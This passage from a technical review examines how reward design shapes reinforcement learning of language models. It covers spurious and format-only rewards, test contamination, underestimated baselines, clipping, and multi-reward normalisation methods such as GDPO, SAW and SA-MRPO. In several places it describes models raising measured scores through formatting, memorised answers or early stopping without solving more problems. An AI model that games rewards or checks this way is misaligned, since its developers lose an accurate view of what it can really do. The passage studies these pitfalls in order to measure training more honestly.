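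Shao and colleagues initially suggested that training was bringing out reasoning skills learned in pretraining. In the abstract of their February 2026 revision, they say that random rewards can produce large gains without any real improvement in capability.

### Perfect format, almost no right answers

A small open test produced the opposite result. The model was an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, trained on 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The prompt asked for the final answer between two tags, and the model was rewarded only for using the tags. Format compliance rose from 43.8% to 100%, while accuracy fell from 22.8% to 2.5%. Accuracy had already dropped to 6.0% within 20 steps.

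Missing tags can't explain the low accuracy, because the test took the last number in each response as the answer, with or without tags. The experiment used only one random seed, so the exact size of the collapse is uncertain.

When the same test rewarded correct answers anywhere in the text, with no format reward, accuracy rose from 25.8% to 33.5% but format compliance fell from 39.0% to 6.2%. With a weight of 0.7 on correctness and 0.3 on format, both rose above their starting levels, accuracy to 32.5% and format compliance to 83.8%.

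In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 base model on GSM8K, starting from 18.3% accuracy. A correctness reward raised accuracy to 44.4%, while two runs with a format-only reward reached 26.0% and 22.5%.

A model can earn any of these format rewards with a wrong answer, so the reward formula alone doesn't explain why the outcomes differ. The starting model may matter more, because a format reward also reinforces whatever reasoning tends to accompany good formatting. None of these experiments tests this explanation directly.

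### Skills the model already had

Shao and colleagues identified reasoning in code as one skill that a format reward can bring out. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 responses, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without.

The format reward made the model write code more often. After 150 steps, 93% of responses contained code and accuracy was 71.4%, higher than at the end of training. The model had switched from prose to code on 152 of the 500 problems, and its right answers on those problems rose from 36 to 119, accounting for 83 of the 110 it gained overall.

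Two further experiments suggest that writing code contributed to the improvement. When Shao and colleagues rewarded a boxed answer only if the response contained no Python, the format reward stopped helping this model. When they made the untrained model begin its responses with "Let's solve this using Python", accuracy rose to 64.4%, slightly above the 63.2% it reached after 300 training steps with the format reward.

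This explanation also fits some of the differences between families. The same opening sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. An instruction-tuned OLMo2 model already wrote code in 98% of its responses, but was right only 21% of the time when it did, compared with 40% when it didn't. An ordinary format reward made this model worse, but a format reward that excluded Python improved it by 8.9 points.

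Code can't be the whole explanation. The wrong-answer reward worked just as well on MATH-500 when it excluded Python. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) also found two logic tasks on which uninformative rewards improved a Llama model that almost never wrote code. Some prose responses scored as wrong may also have contained right answers that the extractor missed. If so, part of the apparent benefit of code was better formatting.

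### Test questions seen in pretraining

If a model has already seen the test questions with their answers, training may only make it recall them more reliably. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, checked for this by showing models only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a test released in May 2025, after Qwen2.5, neither model completed any problem word for word. These results are hard to explain unless Qwen had seen many of the MATH-500 problems.

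Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. A correctness reward produced steady improvement, while random rewards produced small, unstable gains on the five-step problems and even smaller gains on the ten-step ones. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the correctness reward gave partial credit for close answers, while the random reward was always 0 or 1. The experiment also didn't include a format-only reward.

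In *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Wu and colleagues ask why the model's initial accuracy was limited if it had memorised the answers. They suggest that it gave the memorised answers a high probability but the required format a low one, so it could produce those answers once it had learned the format. On this account, contamination and format learning both contribute to the improvement in accuracy.

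Other experiments show gains that memorised test questions can't explain. Mao and colleagues trained checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model with random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems. At one checkpoint, accuracy started at 13.5% and rose by an average of 26.8 points over eight runs, with four runs reaching between 59.0% and 77.5%. But the effect was unreliable. Across twelve checkpoints from mid-training (a stage after pretraining that uses more carefully selected data), the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and only three gained more than 10.

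To test how much the prompt contributed, they also replaced every question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. Training with random rewards raised a model's accuracy from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they replaced the instruction with random tokens too, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% in every evaluation.

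The model therefore improved without real questions, but it did need something in the instruction. The instruction specifies both the task and the answer format, so the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered. Mao and colleagues accept that the improvement may be superficial. For example, the model may just have become more reliable at producing answers it could already find.

### Starting scores that were too low

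A gain also looks larger if the untrained model was tested badly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official figures and standardised evaluations. In most of the papers, the starting scores were much too low, and some trained models scored worse than the properly tested originals. Possible causes of the low starting scores include unsuitable prompts, poor answer extraction, the wrong sampling temperature and short length limits.

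Wu and colleagues also found that the official chat template sharply lowered the untrained model's score. Without the template, the untrained model did about as well as the models trained with uninformative rewards.

Shao and colleagues report in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that a prompt made of meaningless placeholder text raised the untrained model's MATH-500 accuracy by 19.4 points, to about 68.8%. The model trained with the format reward scored lower.

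The random reward still ends 2.0 points above the untrained model's better starting score of 68.8%, but that is only about ten problems out of 500. The wrong-answer reward ends 4.7 points above it, and the correctness reward 9.7 points. Choosing the prompt by its score on the test favours the untrained model, and Shao and colleagues report that their results held across several prompts.

The prompt matters at smaller scales too. Hou's untrained model answered 0.08% of GSM8K questions correctly when given instructions but no examples, and 18.3% when the prompt included three worked examples. Missing tags only partly explain the low score without examples, since 62.6% of those responses had the required tags, but many contained repeated questions or fragments of web code. At a success rate of 0.08%, a group of eight responses has a 99.4% chance of containing no right answers, so a correctness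 reward gives GRPO almost nothing to learn from.

### Effects of the optimiser

Random rewards need a further explanation, because right and wrong answers are equally likely to earn them. GRPO's advantages then average zero for every kind of response, so training shouldn't favour any kind.

Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping favours behaviour that is already common. If the probability ratio is capped at 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.85 can never reach the cap, because its probability would have to rise to 1.02, but a token with a probability of 0.02 reaches it at 0.024. Clipping therefore restrains increases in rare tokens more than in common ones, which would make an existing habit such as writing code more frequent.

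Without clipping, random rewards no longer improved accuracy on average, although some runs still improved greatly by chance. Two of the three methods used to avoid clipping also cut the number of model updates to an eighth, so clipping was not the only thing that changed in those runs.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, got nearly the opposite result with the same model and similar settings. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. But this compares only their sizes. The unclipped part averages zero under random rewards, so a small, consistent bias from clipping could still add up over many steps.

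They propose that stronger models benefit because random rewards do them less harm. If n of G responses are right, the average loss of useful signal is

n(G − n) / G

compared with a correctness reward. For a group of 16, the loss is 4 when half the responses are right and 1.75 when 14 are right. This helps explain why strong models train more steadily, but not why they improve. The loss equals the entire signal that a correctness reward would have provided, so on average nothing useful remains.

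Their experiments show that the effect isn't limited to Qwen's mathematics models. A Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training with random rewards and no clipping, before training became unstable. Chen and colleagues note that there are also signs that this model's predecessors were trained on the test, so the result doesn't rule out memorisation.

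Current performance can't be the only factor either. Mao and colleagues trained two OLMo-2 checkpoints on the same stored responses and random rewards. When the later checkpoint had written the responses, it gained 13.7 points on average, while the earlier one gained 2.9. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on imperfect verifiers, describes the debate as unresolved because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

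At first, while formatting still varies, a format reward gives well-formatted responses positive advantages, so clipping isn't needed to explain its effect. The dispute about clipping therefore matters less for format-only training than for random rewards.

### How much of a gain is formatting

Comparing a format-only run with a correctness run from the same starting model gives a first estimate.

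| Experiment | Before training | Format only | Correctness reward | Share of the correctness gain reached with format only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xin and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 50.8% | 72.6% | 74.6% | 92% |
| Shao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.4% | 63.2% | 78.5% | 47% |
| Hou, OLMo-2 1B, GSM8K | 18.3% | 22.5% and 26.0% | 44.4% | 16% and 30% |

In the small open test, the share would be negative. Even between the two experiments with the same base model and test, it differs by a factor of two, so no single figure applies generally.

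The share also includes more than the gain from readable answers, because a format reward can change how the model reasons. In Hou's experiment, 94.2% of responses were well formatted before training and about 97% afterwards. Even if every newly readable response was right, that would add about 2.8 points, less than the 4.2 and 7.7 points the two runs gained. Training may also have made the model's sampling less random, which could raise its score. The untrained model scored 42.3% on a validation set when it always chose the most likely token, but 21.4% when it sampled.

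In other conditions, a whole gain could come from answers becoming easier to extract. The small open test compared extractors on 500 responses, of which 140 were right according to a language model that read them in full. A strict extractor that required the tags accepted 44 of these, plus 2 wrong ones, so it measured 9% accuracy instead of 28%. A model that learned only to use the tags could triple its measured accuracy without solving another problem. In Lyu's rescoring of published models, described earlier, such formatting changes made up most of the reported gain on some multiple-choice tests but almost none on ordinary mathematics problems.

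Reusing the training reward for evaluation can also hide the problem. Hou's format-only runs at first appeared to have nearly perfect accuracy because the validation code reported the share of well-formatted responses.

A suitable control is a format-only run with the same starting model, prompts and number of steps as the correctness run. The researchers would score the untrained model and both trained models twice, once with the strict extractor and once with a checked judge that accepts a clearly stated answer anywhere. Suppose the results were as follows (the numbers are invented):

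| Model | Strict extractor | Answer accepted anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 50% | 64% |
| Format-only reward | 65% | 66% |
| Correctness reward | 75% | 75% |

The correctness run appears to gain 25 points under the strict extractor, but 14 of those come from the extractor being able to read more of the answers. The format-only run also gains 2 of the remaining 11 points, which leaves 9 for the correctness reward. A fair test would also give the untrained model a good prompt, chosen on separate problems, and use test questions newer than the model. Several runs per reward would show whether the remaining difference is larger than chance variation.

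## Experiments on weights, conditions and separate normalisation

The ablations described so far add or remove a whole reward. Other experiments keep the same rewards and change how training combines them. Researchers have varied the weights, given one reward only to responses that also earn another, and standardised each reward separately before adding them together.

### How GDPO calculates an advantage

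Liu and colleagues, a group at Nvidia, call their version of decoupled normalisation GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization). For response i, it adds up the weighted standardised rewards:

S_i = Σ_k w_k (r_ik − mean_k) / σ_k

where mean_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation of reward k in the group. A reward that doesn't vary within the group contributes nothing. GDPO then subtracts the mean of S over the whole batch of prompts and divides by its standard deviation, s. The values of S in each group already add up to zero, so this last step only divides every advantage in the batch by the same number. It stops the updates from growing as the designer adds rewards. When Liu and colleagues left it out, some runs failed to converge.

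The table compares GRPO with GDPO, before the division by s, on the three groups of eight from the section on adding rewards.

| Responses | GRPO, w = 0.1 | GDPO, w = 0.1 | GDPO, w = 1 | GDPO, w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (all wrong, half well formatted), well formatted | +1 | +0.1 | +1 | +2 |
| Group B (half correct, all well formatted), correct | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Group C (correct ones badly formatted, wrong ones well formatted), correct | +1 | +0.9 | 0 | −1 |

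The format weight now affects group A, so a weight of 0.1 gives it a tenth of the training signal that group B receives. But if every group in the batch resembles group A, s equals w, and dividing by s cancels the weight again. A model that almost never succeeds can therefore still be trained mainly to follow the template.

In group C, the separately normalised rewards still cancel when weighted equally. The same happens in the earlier example of three responses that all total 1, which Liu and colleagues use to recommend GDPO. Each reward there gives non-zero advantages, but the two sets are exact opposites, so with equal weights they add up to zero. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO gives non-zero advantages in this example, which holds for each reward separately but not for their equally weighted sum.

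GDPO separates some reward combinations that GRPO merges. With two responses and two rewards, total rewards of (0, 2) give advantages of ±1.41 before the division by s, which is twice the ±0.71 for (0, 1).

In the earlier formula, the effective weight of a reward under GRPO was w_k σ_k / σ. Under GDPO it is w_k / s, so how much the reward varies within the group no longer matters, provided that it varies at all. This changes which weights are safe. For two rewards of 0 or 1, earning a reward raises the standardised score by 1/σ_k. A correct but badly formatted response therefore beats a wrong but well-formatted one only if

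w < σ_f / σ_c

where w is the format weight, σ_f is the standard deviation of the format reward in the group and σ_c that of the correctness reward. Under GRPO the condition is simply w < 1. If half of sixteen responses are correct and only one is badly formatted, GDPO's limit is 0.48. If one is correct and half are badly formatted, it is 2.07. For groups of sixteen, 0.48 is the lowest limit that can occur, so any smaller weight keeps the intended order in every group.

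### Tool calling

Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO on tool calling, using the data and rewards from *ToolRL* (2025). The format reward is 0 or 1. The correctness reward compares the model's tool calls with the right ones, gives points for matching tool names, parameter names and parameter values, and rescales the total to between −3 and 3. For example, if the right call names a weather tool with a city and a date, a model that gets only the date's value wrong earns 3 of 4 points, for a reward of 6 × 3/4 − 3 = 1.5.

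Liu and colleagues trained each model five times for 100 steps, with four responses per prompt. They tested the models on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool use. These are the averages for Qwen2.5-1.5B:

| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
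| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

On the 3-billion-parameter model, the gains were smaller, from 39.20% to 40.87% in accuracy and from 81.64% to 82.23% in format. The tables don't include the spread across the five runs, so it is hard to tell how much of these gains is due to chance.

Without the division, the model learned to make correct tool calls but never learned the template, hence the 0%. The difference in scale between the rewards probably contributed. In groups where correctness ties, GRPO's division scales small format differences up to the size of any other advantage. Without it, they stay small, while correctness can produce advantages of up to 4.5 elsewhere in the batch. This would make the model learn the template more slowly, but it doesn't obviously explain why the model never learned it at all.

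The difference in scale also complicates the main comparison, between GDPO and GRPO. Separate normalisation removes the correctness reward's sixfold advantage in range, but dividing that reward by six would remove it in GRPO too. Liu and colleagues report no such run, so part of GDPO's gain may come from a better balance between the rewards, which GRPO could also have had with rescaling.

The baseline results are a bigger puzzle. *ToolRL* reports 46.20% for GRPO on the same model and benchmark, 16 points above the GRPO result of Liu and colleagues and 13 points above their GDPO result. For the 3-billion-parameter model, *ToolRL* reports 52.98% with GRPO, while Liu and colleagues report 39.20%. The untrained models scored about the same in both papers (19.41% and 17.88% for the smaller one), so different scoring is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Liu and colleagues say they followed the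 original settings, but their listed configuration includes a small penalty for drifting from a reference model, which *ToolRL* left out. Whatever the cause, the difference between the two groups' GRPO results is about six times the gain from GDPO.

*ToolRL* compared several reward designs and found better results with detailed scoring of tool calls than with coarser scoring, and with gradual changes in reward scale than with abrupt ones. A detailed score can distinguish between responses that would all fail an exact match, so fewer groups end up without a correctness signal. Models that had first learned from worked examples earned higher rewards during training but did worse on the benchmarks, which is a reason not to rely on training curves.

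### Lowering the weight and adding a condition

In their mathematics experiments, Liu and colleagues used one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Both rewards were 0 or 1, so a difference in scale can't explain the results. They trained three models for 500 steps with sixteen responses per prompt, and report a single result for each setting.

With both GDPO and GRPO, the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to keep its answers short within about 100 steps, while its accuracy dropped. Accuracy then recovered better with GDPO than with GRPO, where it began to fall again after about 400 steps. Across three models and five tests, GDPO produced fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. Its accuracy was higher in ten, lower in four and equal in one, so the paper's claim that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO is better supported for length than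 for accuracy.

They then varied the weight of the length reward on DeepSeek-R1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. In a second set of runs, they made the length reward conditional on a correct answer. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests, with the share of overlong answers in brackets. Before this training, the model averaged 68.0% (54.2%).

| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, conditioned |
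|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.3% (0.9%) | 68.8% (0.2%) | 68.3% (10.7%) | 70.4% (4.9%) |
| 0.75 | 67.8% (1.0%) | 68.7% (0.5%) | 70.0% (14.6%) | 70.4% (12.1%) |
| 0.5 | 68.7% (0.9%) | 68.6% (0.5%) | 70.4% (17.1%) | 70.8% (12.3%) |
| 0.25 | 68.8% (2.1%) | 69.3% (1.6%) | 70.6% (20.2%) | 71.2% (13.8%) |

Halving the weight changed little. On AIME, the hardest of the five tests, GDPO's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 53.8% and its share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 0.8%. Adding the condition made a larger difference. At a weight of 1, it raised GDPO's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7% and its share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. The untrained model scored 55.4% on AIME, and 85.6% of its answers were overlong. Every run without the condition was less accurate on AIME than the untrained model, while the GDPO runs with the condition were slightly more accurate and still shortened most answers.

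Averaged over the table, adding the condition raises accuracy by 1.6 points and switching from GRPO to GDPO raises it by 0.7. Liu and colleagues write that loosening the length constraint does not improve accuracy under GRPO. That is true at a weight of 1, but at the three lower weights the condition helped GRPO about as much as GDPO. GDPO still produced fewer overlong answers.

They also write that changing the length reward's weight has more predictable effects once that reward has a condition. On AIME this holds for GRPO, whose share of overlong answers rose steadily from 29.2% to 38.3%, 43.8% and 51.2% as the weight fell. GDPO's share jumped from 12.3% to 31.9% when the weight fell from 1 to 0.75, then barely changed as the weight fell further.

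A group of eight shows why the condition matters. Four answers are correct, two of them short, and four are wrong, three of them short. With equal weights, GDPO gives these advantages before the division by s:

| Response | Length reward for every answer | Length reward only for correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | +1.77 | +2.73 |
| Correct and long | −0.29 | +0.42 |
| Wrong and short | −0.23 | −1.58 |
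| Wrong and long | −2.29 | −1.58 |

Without the condition, training discourages the long correct answers slightly more than the short wrong ones. With it, training reinforces every correct answer, and reinforces the short ones more strongly. The condition also stops training from favouring shorter answers in groups where every answer is wrong.

Liu and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model on programming with the conditioned length reward. With rewards for passing tests and for length, the model trained with GDPO passed 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points more tests on four benchmarks than the one trained with GRPO. When they added a reward for code that runs without errors, the two models passed about the same share of tests, but the GDPO model wrote fewer overlong programs and fewer faulty ones.

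Conversely, a reward for quality can depend on length. In *BalCapRLa*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter vision model at Apple to describe images. They rewarded correct claims, coverage of a reference caption and good writing, but gave the writing reward only if the caption's length was within a set range. When the only limit was a maximum of three times the reference's length, the model wrote very short captions, which contain fewer mistakes. It scored 39.4 on a measure of correctness and completeness, below the untrained model's 43.3. Adding a minimum of half the reference's length raised the score to 54.0.

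The longer captions did much worse in a head-to-head contest between captions, where the score fell from −31.0 to −62.7. With a maximum of twice the reference length, the two scores were 52.0 and −19.0. However, the contest scores are noisy, as apparently the same model scores −12.0 in another of the paper's tables.

### When a reward is nearly saturated

Separate normalisation has a drawback when nearly every response earns a reward, because it penalises the rare failures heavily. If one of sixteen responses breaks the format, its standardised format score is −3.87 and the others get +0.26. In general, a lone failure among n responses gets −√(n − 1). With equal weights and half the answers correct, a correct answer with bad formatting gets an advantage of 1 − 3.87 = −2.87 before the division by s, and a wrong answer with good formatting gets −1 + 0.26 = −0.74. GRPO would give both responses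 the same advantage, whereas GDPO penalises the correct one almost four times as strongly as the wrong one.

The penalty can be larger still when each group contains more samples. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes agent training in which every step of every attempt counted as a separate sample, so a group had up to 200 members. The measured advantages had magnitudes between 5 and 9. That experiment used GRPO, but GDPO standardises in the same way, so the same can happen with it.

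However, a nearly saturated reward of this kind affects only a few groups. If 99% of responses follow the template, about 15% of groups of sixteen contain a failure, and the format reward contributes nothing to the rest. A strong push in those few groups may even help by keeping the model from drifting away from the template. Lowering the format reward's weight is enough to stop it from overriding correctness.

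The objection is more serious for graded rewards, as He, Bi and colleagues (2026) illustrate with an example in *SAW*. Four responses earn nearly the same score on a reward that the model has already mastered, with one 0.05 above the average and one 0.05 below. On a second reward, which the model is still learning, only the response with the slightly low score succeeds. GDPO gives that response −1.41 for the trivial difference and +1.73 for the success, a total of +0.32. The response with the slightly high score gets +1.41 and −0.58, a total of +0.84, so GDPO prefers it even though it failed on the reward that still matters. GRPO prefers the successful response, because 0.05 is small compared with the second reward.

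GRPO has a similar problem when both differences are small. In another example from the paper, a response's first success on the new reward adds 0.04, but its score on the mastered reward dips by 0.03. The two nearly cancel, and a response that was only lucky on the mastered reward gets an advantage of +1.63.

*RAGEN-2* (2026), a paper on training agents, gives some theoretical support for the general worry. It proves a lower bound on the error in the estimated update for a prompt, proportional to the noise variance divided by the reward variance. If the noise stays constant while the reward's standard deviation falls from 0.2 to 0.02, the bound rises a hundredfold. If there is no noise, the bound is zero. Separate normalisation is therefore riskier with a judge that might score the same response differently on a second pass than with a rule that checks tags.

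Zhu, Su and Liu (2026) draw the opposite conclusion about saturation. In *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, they argue that the format reward saturates early and then dominates the total, diluting more informative rewards. They trained a 2-billion-parameter vision model to name car models, aircraft, flowers and pet breeds, using up to five kinds of reward, including format, length and two graded measures of how close an answer was. Like GDPO, their multi-reward normalisation standardises each reward separately.

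The arithmetic doesn't support this reason. As in group B, a reward that every response earns has no effect on the advantages. If only a few responses miss it, separate normalisation increases its influence. The method can still help by balancing rewards with different scales, and their rewards also differed in scale.

### Weights that follow the model's progress

He and colleagues respond to the problem by changing the weights at every step. Their method, stage-aware weighting (SAW), calculates each reward's coefficient of variation (its standard deviation divided by its mean) over the whole batch and sets the weights in proportion to these coefficients. A reward therefore loses weight as its scores become high and uniform.

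For a reward of 0 or 1 that a share p of responses earn, the coefficient is √((1 − p)/p). If half the answers are correct and 15 of 16 are well formatted, the coefficients are 1 and 0.26. Scaled to average 1, as SAW does for GDPO, the weights are 1.59 and 0.41. The penalty for the one format failure in the group of sixteen is then 1.59 instead of 3.87, the same as for a wrong answer. However, the coefficient depends on where the scale starts, so adding a positive constant to every score makes a reward look more uniform than it is, a limitation that He and colleagues acknowledge.

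In the test of SAW on the tool-calling task, correctness levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, while the format reward was still near zero and rose only later. Format isn't always easier to learn than correctness, so a designer who fixed a low format weight in advance would have slowed format learning here.

The gains in accuracy were small. Adding SAW to GRPO raised accuracy from 32.55% to 33.53% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 36.27% to 36.35% for the 3-billion-parameter model. Adding it to GDPO raised accuracy from 33.82% to 34.02% and from 35.58% to 36.62%, respectively. These figures are averages over four evaluations, which reduces the noise from testing but not the variation between training runs. SAW also slightly improved summaries of Reddit posts, but the same model supplied the rewards and scored the results. SAW added less than 3% to the time per step, while an alternative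 method that compares the gradients of the different rewards added about 160 to 190%.

*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a more direct measure of progress. Its method, SA-MRPO, multiplies each GDPO weight by (1 − m)^γ, where m is the batch's average reward as a share of the possible range and γ controls the strength. With γ = 0.75, a format reward with m = 15/16 keeps 12.5% of its weight, and a correctness reward with m = 1/2 keeps 59%. The method assumes that the model can attain the rest of the range, which may be false. If a verifier wrongly rejects some correct answers, the average correctness reward never reaches its maximum and keeps a high weight even when the model has little left to learn.

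In their most useful experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 with rewards for correctness and short answers. They used two or three random seeds for each method and included several competing methods, among them DVAO, which adjusts the weights according to the variance of each reward, and GD²PO, which discards responses whose rewards conflict.

| Method | Average accuracy on four mathematics tests | Average length in tokens |
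|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% ± 0.7 | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% ± 1.0 | 487 |
| GD²PO | 39.5% ± 0.8 | 478 |
| DVAO | 40.0% ± 2.2 | 508 |
| SAW | 47.4% ± 1.7 | 855 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | 49.9% ± 2.1 | 856 |

Only SA-MRPO was more accurate than the untrained model, and its gain was about as large as the variation between seeds. The other methods made answers shorter but less accurate. GRPO had the worst trade-off, with answers that were longer and much less accurate than GDPO's.

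SAW and SA-MRPO produced more accurate answers than GDPO, but their answers were about 75% longer. Both methods reduce the weight of a length reward that the model already earns. A lower fixed weight might have had a similar effect under GDPO, but the table doesn't include that comparison. SAW and SA-MRPO can be compared directly because their answers were equally long, and the 2.5-point gap in accuracy between them is not much larger than the variation between seeds.

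In separate mathematics experiments with one run per setting, SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons. It also exceeded the length limit more often in 10 of them, although never in more than 1.7% of answers. Wang and colleagues chose different values of γ for different experiments, which may favour their method somewhat.

Ichihara and colleagues proposed a way to equalise the influence of rewards in September 2025, four months before GDPO. Their method, MO-GRPO, rescales the rewards according to their variances so that they all contribute equally and the designer doesn't have to tune their scales by hand. They report that it learned more stably than GRPO in a toy problem with repeated choices, in translation and in following instructions. Equal influence is a sensible default when the goals matter equally, but designers usually don't want correctness and formatting to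 matter equally.

Hu and colleagues developed a method based on the correlations between rewards. They worked out that applying it to GDPO's final step multiplies every advantage in the batch by the same factor, which can change the size of the update but not the balance between the rewards. They don't claim that the combination is generally better.

Reward weights can also follow a schedule fixed in advance. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026), in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, trained models to turn an image into a short list of facts and then answer from the list alone. One set of rewards scored the response written with the image in view, and another scored the answer written from the list. Over the first 30% of training, the weight of the first set fell from 1 to 0 while the weight of the second rose from 0 to 1. This let the model learn to write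 usable lists before training pushed it to shorten them. Their comparisons don't separate the effect of the schedule from the rest of the method.

A timetable can change how strict a reward is instead of how much it weighs. According to *MATCH* (2026), another paper on training models to use tools, a method called Tool-Zero changes the strictness of its correctness score in this way. Timetables depend on a guess about how fast the model will learn, whereas SAW and SA-MRPO respond to measured scores. A timetable that assumed the model would learn formatting first would have been wrong in the tool-calling task.

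### Comparing responses without a weighted sum

All of these methods end by adding the rewards, so a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. GD²PO prevents this in some cases by leaving out any response that is above the group's average on one reward and below it on another. In group C it leaves out all eight responses, so the group has no effect on training.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *GPDPO* that this filter discards too much. In their tool-calling experiments with two rewards, 23% of the discarded responses had exactly the right sequence of tool calls. The filter's decision also depended on the other responses in the group. When they enlarged the group from 4 to 64 but kept the same target responses, the decision changed for 16% of those responses with two rewards and 27% with three.

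GPDPO keeps the filter but also uses pairs of responses that include a discarded one. One response dominates another if it is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one. When a pair includes a discarded response and one response dominates the other, GPDPO adds a loss that makes the better response more likely relative to the worse one. For example, a group might contain one response that is correct and well formatted, one that is only correct, one that is only well formatted and one that is neither. GD²PO discards the middle two. GPDPO still uses them in its loss, which makes both less likely relative to the first response and more likely relative to the last.

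It learns nothing about which of the middle two is preferable, since neither dominates the other. This protects the model from a badly chosen weight, but the pairs also can't teach it to prefer correctness over formatting. Group C has no dominating pairs, so GPDPO uses neither the correct answers nor the wrong ones.

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and tested them on 597 tool-use questions. They used one reward for correctness and another for longer reasoning, up to 512 words. Half of the experiments also included a format reward.

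| Model and number of rewards | GRPO | GDPO | GD²PO | GPDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, two | 60.47% | 60.97% | 62.48% | 64.99% |
| 1.7B, three | 59.80% | 61.14% | 62.48% | 63.32% |
| 4B, two | 64.82% | 65.49% | 64.66% | 66.00% |
| 4B, three | 64.15% | 62.31% | 63.32% | 65.33% |

GPDPO scored highest in all four rows, but each score is from a single evaluation of one selected checkpoint. With 597 questions, each score has a sampling error of about 2 points, and only the 4.5-point lead over GRPO in the top row is clearly larger than that.

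### Other groups' results for GDPO

Most of these papers test their authors' own methods. The comparisons between GRPO and GDPO are the closest to independent replications. He, Xu and Wang and their colleagues used GDPO as a baseline to beat, so they had no particular reason to make it look better than GRPO. The teams led by Ye and by Chen had adopted GDPO for their own systems.

| Study and model | Task | GRPO | GDPO |
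|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Tool calling | 32.55% | 33.82% |
| He and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | Tool calling | 36.27% | 35.58% |
| Xu and colleagues, Qwen3, four settings | Tool calling | 59.80% to 64.82% | Higher in three, lower in one |
| Wang and colleagues, 7B model derived from DeepSeek-R1 | Mathematics | 33.2% | 42.6% |
| Ye and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Image captions, score | 38.0 | 52.0 |
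| Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | General questions about images | 38.6% | 38.7% |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Mathematics with diagrams | 54.1% | 54.2% |

GDPO scored higher in eight of these ten comparisons, though the size of the gain varied widely. Results are mixed in tool calling, the task on which Liu and colleagues first tested it. They found a gain at both 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, but He and colleagues, using nearly the same set-up, found a gain at 1.5 billion and a loss at 3 billion.

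GDPO's two large gains over GRPO come from runs in which GRPO made the model worse than before training. In the captioning experiment, GRPO lowered the score from 43.3 to 38.0, while GDPO raised it to 52.0. The three rewards were graded scores that behaved differently during training, and Ye and colleagues attribute GRPO's failure to the detail it loses when it adds them together. In the mathematics experiment, both methods reduced accuracy, but GRPO reduced it far more. GDPO may therefore be most useful when the summed rewards are badly balanced, and it seems to add little when GRPO already works well.

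Chen and colleagues report an average gain of 2 points over GRPO across their settings, but the table above uses their strongest recipe for preparing the model, where the gain on these tests was 0.1 points. Their version of GDPO is also only partly decoupled because, according to their appendix, they add up the rewards within each of the two sets before standardising the two sums.

None of these models has more than 8 billion parameters. In the best experiments, Liu and colleagues varied the length weight from 0.25 to 1 in mathematics but reported only one result per setting, while Wang and colleagues repeated their training runs but did not vary GDPO's fixed weights. A comparison that both varied the weights and repeated the runs would show whether GDPO, SAW and SA-MRPO achieve a better trade-off between accuracy and length than GRPO with a better-chosen weight.

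## Experiments with rewards for length

A reward for short answers conflicts with the outcome reward more directly than a format reward does, because hard problems can need long solutions. A model can also earn the length reward easily by stopping early, whether or not it has solved the problem.

Developers add length rewards because much of a long response can be unnecessary. Chang and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs produced about 40% of its reasoning after first reaching its final answer, in both correct and incorrect responses.

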